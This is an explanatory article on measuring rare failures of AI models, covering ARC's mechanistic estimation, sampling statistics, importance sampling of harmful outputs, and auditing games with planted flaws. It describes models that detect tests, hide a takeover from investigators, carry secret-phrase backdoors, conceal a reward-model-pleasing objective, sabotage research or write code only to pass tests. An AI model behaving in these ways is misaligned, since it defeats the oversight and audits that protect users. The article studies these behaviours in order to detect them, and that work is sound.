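In the second case, if there were time for only 512 runs, the estimator would do only slightly better than sampling, so ARC promises only to match sampling in general. It expects to do much better on trained networks, because training gives them a lot of structure. That expectation is separate from the conjecture and matters more for safety, since an estimator that only matched sampling wouldn't help find a one-in-a-billion failure.

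### What "mechanistic" rules out

Suppose an estimator starts with a simple argument that a network's average output is 0, then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator, in ARC's sense, must return 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 if *n* is 20, because nothing in its explanation connects the 100 inputs it checked with the other 1,048,476.

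This strictness is meant for models that behave well whenever someone is likely to be looking. It looks perverse if the network really does output 1 every time, but ARC replies that there should then be a short explanation of why, and that the estimator may return 1 once it has that explanation.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the parts of a model as well as the whole. For instance, if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator may not treat them as correlated in general. It may choose at random which cases to examine, as long as it does not generalise from them to the rest.

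The missing definition matters when such an estimate is cited in a safety case, because a reviewer couldn't check whether a complicated algorithm had broken the rule somewhere. An estimate can also follow the rule and still be inaccurate. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a 2026 collection of tiny networks for researchers to explain, gives the example of a network that chooses between ten numbers. Guessing before any analysis that its accuracy is 10% counts as a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one.

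### Understanding by an algorithm

Most interpretability research tries to give people a partial understanding of a network. ARC instead wants a full explanation that an estimation algorithm can use, even if it is as large as the network and as unreadable to a person.

In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director, Christiano (2026), describes how a mechanistic estimator would work for a chess program. It would give the program a lower probability of winning in games where the program wasn't trying to win, without ever stating that it wasn't trying. For a more dangerous model, one could ask how likely an investigation would be to find something terribly wrong, and that probability should jump when the model starts trying to take over. Christiano acknowledges that it might not jump if the model could hide the takeover from any investigation.

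A safety reviewer would receive a probability but no readable account of the model behind it. This raises the concern Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues have about safety cases that nobody really understands. Reviewers could test the method on events common enough to measure by sampling. For the very rare events that make the method attractive, though, they would have to assume that its accuracy on common events carries over, which is the kind of inference the method was designed to avoid. A mathematical proof about the method's accuracy would be better evidence, and ARC has one for a simple class of networks.

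### Networks with random weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate the average output of a given MLP over random, normally distributed inputs. The MLP is untrained, and its weights are drawn at random.

Calculus can give the exact average output of a single neuron. If the neuron outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and its input follows a standard normal distribution, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from a hundred random samples would typically be off by about 0.06.

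In a larger network, the signals soon stop following a bell curve exactly. The researchers keep track of the departures with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Those of third order and above are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution differs from it, including joint effects among three or more neurons. The method, cumulant propagation, works through the network from input to output:

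1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs, which are known.
2. At each multiplication by a weight matrix, calculate how the matrix changes the cumulants.
3. At each layer of neurons, replace the neuron's response with a polynomial approximation and use it to estimate the new cumulants.
4. At the end, read off the first-order cumulants, which are the average outputs.

There are too many cumulants to track them all, so the method stops at some order *K*. For a network *n* neurons wide with a fixed number of layers, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ. Wu and colleagues prove, for neurons with polynomial responses, that their best version reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to *n*/ε² when ε² is at most about 1/*n*². Sampling needs time proportional to *n*²/ε², so the method, which never runs the network on an input, is faster by a factor proportional to *n*.

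In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, ARC's method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. ARC's code often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised it.

The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event. ARC would eventually like to use estimates like these to train models, so that a model could learn to avoid a disaster that never occurred in its training data. In a first experiment, the researchers used their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another. This worked, but it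 was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

Depth is still a serious weakness, even in untrained networks. In 2026, ARC set up a public contest to find better methods for random networks and allowed contestants to use sampling. The first phase used networks with 32 layers, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then made the networks four times wider and half as deep to give methods like ARC's a better chance. Even the first-phase networks had fewer layers than Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model.

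### From random networks to trained ones

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so a method that works on random weights might be extended through training, one update at a time. ARC expects this inductive step to be much harder.

The method depends on the weights being random because it ignores high-order cumulants, which are usually small in random networks. But training can make particular ones important. For example, an estimator that tracked only averages and pairwise correlations could miss the insecure line of code that appears only when three features are active together. A language model might contain many such joint effects, some involving dozens of neurons. ARC hopes that extra "advice" could identify which of them the estimator should track.

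The networks in *AlgZoo* show how much work remains. They have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and many have to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest one that ARC describes in detail has ten weights and reads two numbers. ARC showed that the signs and rough sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer for most inputs. For the rest, the answer depends on two quantities being equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated that the network should be wrong about once in 13,000 tries, which is very close to the measured rate. Getting that figure by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

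ARC also asks whether such an explanation is complete, using a method it calls surprise accounting. The researchers count, in bits, the facts they had to look up in the weights. Here they needed 14 bits for signs and sizes, 4 for comparisons and 22 for the two near-equalities, or 40 in total. They then add any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy, which here was almost none. An explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the amount of selection, also in bits, that training applied to the weights. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard. The selection can be hard to measure, but the method gives auditors a total to compare with it, which reading a feature dictionary does not.

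The largest *AlgZoo* network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights, and ARC's estimate for it roughly matches sampling. The next network it studied closely has 432 weights and 16 neurons, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do, including one that holds the largest number seen up to the previous step. Most of the other eleven are densely connected, and ARC couldn't turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough.

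No developer could put an estimate of this kind in a safety case for a language model today. Christiano points out that people can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem but cannot predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

Christiano, who leads ARC's programme, says progress on trained networks depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He still thinks the programme is worth pursuing because success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

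### Inputs that follow no formula

Nobody can describe the messages people send to a chat assistant with a formula, as Wu and colleagues could for their inputs. Estimating how often an assistant causes harm requires some account of what people ask it and how often, which no analysis of the assistant's weights will provide.

ARC proposes to learn about inputs from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. It reasons that training has heavily optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas the natural processes that generate the data haven't been selected this way. For instance, one could use samples to fit a generative model that turns random noise into realistic inputs, then estimate the behaviour of the two models together.

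This division seems reasonable for ordinary users, but it is much less convincing for attackers, who can type in a disastrous input no matter how rare it is under the assumed distribution.

ARC plans to try to address this by searching for the distribution of inputs that makes a catastrophe most likely, while training the model to make it less likely. Some of these distributions would be impossible to sample from. For example, a model might misbehave only when its prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number chosen to be too hard to factor. Testers could not write that prompt, but a mechanistic estimate of the model's behaviour might still reveal the danger.

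The plan also needs a program that decides which outputs count as catastrophic, and a model more capable than that program might produce catastrophic outputs that the program accepts. ARC hopes to detect when an output looks acceptable for an unusual reason, which it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. Nobody has yet stated this idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.

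### Scrambled weights and watching training

The code scrambling that could hide a network's features from an auditor would also defeat ARC's estimates if they were computed from the finished weights. Someone could train a model to misbehave on one secret phrase and then scramble it, and the auditor would be no more able to find the misbehavior than a customer typing prompts.

ARC replies that the auditor should watch the model being trained. In one version of the matching sampling principle, an explaining algorithm runs alongside the training algorithm. It receives the same random choices and updates, and builds the explanation as structure forms in the weights. The explaining algorithm may take about as long as training, which could double the cost of making a model. ARC calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe".

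Observing training can reveal things that the finished weights don't. For example, a training process might try a huge number of random networks and keep the one with the most extreme behaviour. The chosen network may contain no pattern that explains its behaviour, but an observer of the process would know how it was chosen. The estimator would have to rely on the observer's explanation without verifying it, which the principle allows. The accuracy that ARC hopes to prove is also an average over the random choices made in training, so a developer would still have to argue that the model it wants to release isn't an exception.

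If the reply works, it also limits who can supply the evidence. A developer could run the explaining algorithm during training, perhaps with an outside inspector present, but a company that downloads a finished model or a government institute that receives only the weights could not.

So far the reply is mostly a plan. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the final set of weights. But in 2026 one of its researchers wrote that ARC didn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

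## What random sampling can and cannot establish

No developer can yet work out from a language model's weights how often it will cause harm. Testers can estimate the rate by running the model on randomly chosen inputs, even if no one understands how it works. Auditors can also randomly sample a model's features or neurons. If a sample meets certain conditions and reveals no problems, they can use simple arithmetic to calculate how much that result proves.

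### The rule of three

If a model fails in a share *p* of conversations, and testers examine *n* conversations chosen independently and at random, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, the testers find the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* independent random trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Testers therefore need about 300 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and about 3 million to show that it is below one in a million. A single failure in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

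An assistant that holds 10 million conversations a day holds 3.65 billion a year. To show that it should produce fewer than one bad conversation a year, testers would need about 11 billion trials without a failure, or three years of traffic. At any scale, testers need three times a period's traffic, without a failure, to show that they should expect fewer than one failure in that period.

### Sampling from a list of features

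The largest dictionary that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries. If auditors read 3,000 of them at random and found nothing harmful, they could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of the entries are harmful. That would still allow for up to about 34,000 harmful entries. If only one entry were harmful, the sample would have less than a 0.01% chance of including it.

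The number of entries that auditors have to read depends on how many harmful ones there are to find:

| Harmful entries in the dictionary | Entries to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 34,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 million |
| 10 | 8.8 million |
| 1 | 32.3 million |

Random sampling works well for detecting widespread problems. If a tenth of a dictionary's labels were wrong, a few hundred random checks would reveal the problem. But reliably finding a single dangerous entry would require checking almost the whole list.

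Reading every entry still leaves statistical uncertainty, because readers make mistakes. If a reader wrongly flags one harmless entry in a thousand, as assumed earlier, this dictionary would produce about 34,000 false alarms. A second reader with the same error rate would cut these to about 34 if the two readers' mistakes were unrelated, but some entries probably look suspicious to everyone. Software engineers met this problem when they had separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that this made systems more reliable, but much less so than if the failures had been independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version.

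Missing a harmful entry is worse than raising a false alarm, because only flagged entries are followed up. Measuring the miss rate requires testing the reader on entries already known to be harmful. If the reader caught all of 300 such entries, the miss rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, the reader would have a 63% chance of missing at least one harmful entry in a dictionary that contained 100 of them. So even if the reader has read every entry and found nothing, the conclusion that none are harmful still relies on a sample, and it assumes that any unknown harmful entries resemble the 300 known ones.

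### Kinds that no one has seen yet

Auditors also want to know how much they haven't found. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next item sampled will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the size of the sample. For example, if a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies and 20 species appear only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20/1,000, or 2%.

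The estimate requires no assumption about how many species there are. A species that makes up a share *p* of all butterflies has probability *p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ of being missed in the first *N* catches and then caught in the next. Its probability of appearing exactly once in *N* catches is *Np*(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing the second expression by *N* gives almost exactly the first, and the same is true when each is summed over all species.

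Auditors could estimate how often a model will use dictionary entries they haven't yet seen by running it on random text and counting each time an entry is active. If 100 million activations included 5,000 entries that were active only once, about 0.005% of future activations would come from unseen entries. With 300 entries active per token, roughly one token in 67 would involve an unseen entry. These figures are approximate because activations within the same text are related. An auditor could use the estimate to decide when to stop collecting text.

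But the estimate misses any feature that has no entry in the dictionary, however often the model uses it. The estimate also gives the share of activity that unseen entries account for, which can be tiny even when there are many of them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In a system with 1,000 faults distributed this way, that third would together cause about one error every 15 years. A tester could correctly conclude that unseen faults accounted for almost no failures and still have missed a third of the faults.

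For ordinary users that conclusion may be good enough. An attacker who discovers one of the rare faults can trigger it every day.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Aircraft engineers ran into the limits of testing long before AI developers did. Regulators commonly ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to measure reliability near this level. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

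Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help much, because the common ones appear first and each later fix removes less of the risk. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extended the trends for six experimental programs down to the aviation target and calculated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

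Fixing one fault can introduce another. If developers retrain a language model after a failure, the earlier failure-free trials tested a different model, so counting them as evidence for the retrained model requires an argument that retraining introduced no new faults.

The target in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is a chance of mass deaths below one in ten million per year. Random sampling cannot realistically show that a system meets this target, because developers would need about 30 million years of deployment without such an event.

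Language models have one advantage over flight computers because developers can run many thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli noted that testing becomes feasible for a system that acts rarely but can be tested quickly. For example, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input would need only 16 days of testing to meet their target. An AI system that makes one very important decision a month might fit this description if testers could simulate the decision realistically.

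Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their 1993 argument now that computing was much cheaper. They accepted that much longer simulated tests had become feasible, but noted that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the program that judges the results is trustworthy. Judging a language model's answers is harder than judging whether a valve closed. If the judge overlooks a tenth of bad answers at random, a clean sample of *n* supports a bound of about 3.3/*n* on the rate of bad answers, slightly weaker than the 3/*n* supported by a perfect judge. If the judge always overlooks one kind of bad answer, no number of trials will bound how often the model gives it.

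### What prior knowledge adds

Perhaps testers shouldn't have to start from nothing. In Bayesian statistics, people state what they believe before a test and then update that belief on the results. Littlewood and Strigini applied this to a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For an observer who started with no information about the failure rate, they derive:

Chance of surviving another *t* hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

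An observer who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that it will survive another 1,000. The observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure before giving even odds that it will survive another billion.

An observer who starts with more confidence can replace *t*₀ in this formula with *b* + *t*₀, where *b* is the number of hours the observer gave the program even odds of surviving before the test. To give the program even odds of surviving a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer needs *b* to be 999,000, which means believing nearly the whole claim before the test begins.

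A company might base such a strong belief on its record. Under similar assumptions, if a development process has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A company whose last eight models were all safe could therefore claim a 90% chance that the ninth is too. Even that is generous, because the formula assumes the ninth model is like the other eight, when it is probably more capable.

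Evidence from inside a model could support the claim that it never fails in a particular way, which a track record can't do. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence that a system fails rarely from evidence that it never fails, which they call evidence for the probability of perfection. Careful design and proof mostly supply the second kind. A finding that a model lacks the mechanism for some failure would also be evidence of the second kind, because the model then can't fail in that way however long it runs.

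The difference matters over long periods. Let auditors be 90% confident that a model has no mechanism for a certain failure, and let them assume nothing about how often it fails if they are wrong. If *u* is the chance that a model with the mechanism would pass *n* random trials, then after *n* clean trials the chance of a failure in the next *n* is:

0.1 × *u*(1 − *u*) / (0.9 + 0.1*u*)

The chance of failure in the next *n* trials is largest when *u* is about 0.49, where it equals 2.6%. The auditors can therefore use 2.6% as a worst case without knowing *u*. Over any longer period, the chance stays below 10%. An observer who starts with no information and sees the same clean trials has to allow for a 50% chance of failure in the next *n* trials, and that chance approaches 100% as the period grows.

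The auditors' remaining doubt limits how low a failure probability they can claim. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that safety cases should treat such doubt formally, since claims about reliability are rarely certain. For example, suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. If the expert is wrong, the system might fail every time, so a cautious reviewer can claim only that the chance of failure on the next use is below about 1%. Nearly all of that 1% comes from the expert's doubt, so lowering the claimed failure rate would hardly change it.

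Another response is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who need greater reliability have to add separate safety mechanisms. An AI developer could likewise limit what a model can do on its own, so that the safety case doesn't depend on a failure rate that no one can demonstrate.

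### Conditions for a sample to count

All these calculations assume that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability is specific to its environment, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. Even a fair sample of last month's conversations may not represent next month's, because users may have discovered a new jailbreak or the model may have been given access to a bank account.

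The trials also have to be independent. Developers often produce large test sets by having a language model write variations on a few scenarios. If 3,000 test prompts come from 30 scenarios, and only the scenario determines whether the model fails, the developers have effectively run 30 trials. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 10%, rather than the 0.1% they would get by counting each prompt as a separate trial.

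The hardest condition to check is that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Unlike flight software, a language model might look for signs that it is being tested. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) notes that a deceptively aligned model would look for clues about whether it is in training or deployment. If such a model recognised 99.9% of test prompts, only 3,000 of 3 million trials would be informative. The testers would report a bound of one in a million when the evidence supported only one in a thousand, and they could not detect the error from the results.

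Some of these conditions are easier to meet when auditors examine the model's internals. Neurons and dictionary entries can all be listed, so a computer can draw a random, independent sample of them, which is rarely possible with future conversations. The weights also stay the same whether or not the model recognises a test, so an auditor can work out from them what a neuron adds to the output without relying on the model to behave the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

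Most descriptions of neurons and features are based on activations on test prompts, so they depend on which prompts the auditor tries. A neuron that is active only when the model classifies its situation as real deployment could be inactive on every one of those prompts. A representative sample of units also does not give a representative sample of behaviour, because units that are harmless individually can produce harmful behaviour together.

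Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model could meet in deployment. Any disaster would then have some probability under the distribution, but likely one far too small to detect by ordinary sampling, so testers would need better ways to estimate very small probabilities.

### Making rare outputs common

Importance sampling is a standard way to do this. Testers sample from a different distribution in which the rare event is common, then correct for the change by giving each event a weight:

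Weight = probability under the original distribution / probability under the new one

Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and a modified version gives it half the time. Each harmful answer from the modified version gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 50 of 100 samples from the modified version are harmful, the weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 100 gives the original model's rate of 0.0001. Getting 50 harmful answers from the original model would take about 500,000 samples.

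*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first showed why a single answer to each question can mislead. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five small open models that developers had trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

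An automated judge classified the answers as harmful or harmless, and small errors matter at this scale. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The researchers acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

To estimate the rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing and steered the model away from refusal, which made harmful answers more common. They could keep the steered model close to the original by blending the two models' predictions or by using the steered model for only the first part of an answer. They then weighted the harmful answers as above. The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. If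 500 samples from the original model contained no harmful answers, they would show only that the rate was below 0.6%.

The method works only if the steered model produces the same kinds of harm as the original. If half of the original model's harmful answers were of a kind that steering didn't make more common, a few hundred samples would probably miss that half. The estimate would then be half the true value, and nothing would indicate the error.

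Small changes in wording also had large effects on the estimated harm rate. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated harm rate of 5 in a trillion for one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but about 1 in 670 for one rewording of it. An accurate rate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about the rate for another, even when both ask for the same thing.

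### Comparing two approaches to rare inputs

Wu and Hilton, at ARC, studied rare failures that depend on the input. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or "He screamed:" followed by capital letters. For each combination of model and prompt type, they chose up to 256 tokens that the model would output between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion. They found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts. They allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

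Two of the methods used importance sampling on the prompts. One sampled individual input tokens more often if they tended to raise the target token's score. The other took a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time, so it could account for how tokens interact.

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, don't need to find a prompt that produces the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate how often the gap should reach zero. The other records the model's final activations on 65,536 prompts and splits each set of activations into two parts. It treats the two parts as independent and combines each first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial examples. It then calculates how many of them would produce the target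 token.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate based on its ratio to the true rate, with lower scores being better. A score of 1.5 means the estimate was about four times too low or eleven times too high.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation: bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation: recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
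| Importance sampling: separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling: whole prompts | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every size. More samples improved the recombination method only up to a point, because its two parts were not fully independent.

ARC still prefers the method that did worse in the test as a long-term approach, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which is sometimes impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a code designed so that no one can work out the input from it. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. The same reasoning led ARC to conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always match sampling. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation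 in Language Models* acknowledges that the test was artificial, since a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out. The failures that matter are more likely to involve long outputs or a series of actions.

The scores in the table are also more favourable than an auditor could expect. Many estimates came out as exactly zero, which the scoring formula can't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a correction fitted to the true rates. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know the true rates in practice. They repeated the comparison with a score that works with zeros, so no adjustment was needed. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable prompt and returned zero, which is the worst possible error if a reviewer takes it to mean that the failure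 can't happen.

Parulekar and Liu added a method that approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with many sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes altered copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the sets pass each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. This method usually did best when the score weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, recombining activations did better, because it tends to overestimate. A reviewer deciding whether to release a model would probably prefer recombining activations, since missing a disaster is worse than raising a false alarm.

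### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small test

A developer who can estimate the risk of each prompt still has to predict what will happen over millions of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a small test. They call the chance that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, they expect:

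−log *Q*(*n*) = *A*/*n*ᶜ

The developer estimates the constants *A* and *c* by fitting a line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose *Q*(100) is 10⁻⁸ and *Q*(1,000) is 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Under the formula, it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 4.5 at 10,000 and about 3.4 at 100,000. The developer would therefore expect the riskiest of 100,000 prompts to cause harm about once in 2,400 tries, although no prompt in a test of 1,000 was likely to cause any.

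The researchers tested this on Claude models, using 100,000 computer-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all settings, forecasts were this accurate 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

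An estimate that could be off by a factor of ten either way is useful for deciding whether a model needs more work, but that is a wide margin for a safety case with a numerical threshold. The largest deployments in the study were only about a thousand times the size of the tests, whereas a popular assistant may receive billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend that far, but they couldn't check.

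They also assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. They did not study what happens when the two distributions differ, and they note that real attackers may adapt to the model.

The forecast depends on risk rising gradually from ordinary prompts to the worst ones, so that the ten riskiest prompts in a small test give some warning of riskier prompts outside it. This seems reasonable for a model that has learned, imperfectly, to refuse dangerous requests, but much less so for a model that someone has trained to misbehave on one secret phrase. Every prompt without the phrase could have an elicitation probability of practically zero, and the ten riskiest prompts in the test would then look the same as those of a model with no secret phrase.

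## Tests in which the flaw is known

A model that misbehaves only on one secret phrase could pass any realistic number of random tests. Researchers can train such a model, give it to auditors who don't know what is wrong with it, and see whether they find the flaw. Repeating this with many models gives a detection rate, the share of planted flaws that the auditors find. This is the most direct way to measure how often auditors miss a flaw when they examine only part of a model.

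With a detection rate, a developer can work out how reassuring a clean audit should be. Let *q* be the chance, before the audit, that the model has a serious flaw. Let *d* be the detection rate and *f* the chance that the auditors raise a false alarm about a sound model. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw becomes:

*q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*))

A developer who thinks a model has a 10% chance of being flawed should lower that estimate to about 5% if auditors who find half of all flaws, and raise no false alarms, find nothing. To lower it to 0.1%, the auditors would have to find 99.1% of flaws. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that they can find that many would take about 330 different planted flaws, all of them found.

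### A model trained to please its graders

The best-known test of this kind is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One team trains a model with a known flaw, and other teams try to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the researchers planted the flaw in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5.

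The training had two stages. In the first, the model learned from text that included invented documents about an invented academic paper. The paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The biases ranged from harmless, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, to dangerous, such as scoring answers lower if they advise people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to do whatever its training indicated a reward model would score highly.

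Auditors had to identify that objective to win, so a list of odd habits wasn't enough. Three of the four human teams succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*. That is encouraging, but four attempts are too few to estimate the true success rate precisely; it could be anywhere from 19% to 99% (a 95% confidence interval). The test also covered only one flaw in one model. The same people can't repeat it once they know the answer, and there are few expert auditors to replace them.

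### Agents in place of people

AI agents can play the game many times because each run starts with no memory of the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the win rate rose to 42%.

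Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time. If Anthropic combined many more than four agents, the agents probably made the same mistakes, or some right answers were lost when the findings were combined. The researchers also used this game to develop the agent, so it may do better here than it would on a new game.

A second agent in the same project looked for any kind of worrying behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations with a model. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced. A commenter on the post said that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous behaviours: doing research badly on purpose and writing code only to pass its tests. If so, the 70% overstates how much of the danger the agent found.

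### Features and training data

Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning the game. Later work suggests that the two partly duplicated each other. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the 2025 agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The successful autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

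Auditors of a real model may not know which data caused a flaw, and such data may not exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game with a dictionary trained only on general text. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. The dictionary didn't reliably improve the agents' success rate, whether or not they could also search the training data.

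The agents had more success with a natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short English passage, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that passage. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction accurate. In a typical winning run, an agent got the model to write a recipe with chocolate in it. The agent then read the passages for that answer, which described the choice as a known reward-model bias. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with this tool and no training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without it they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

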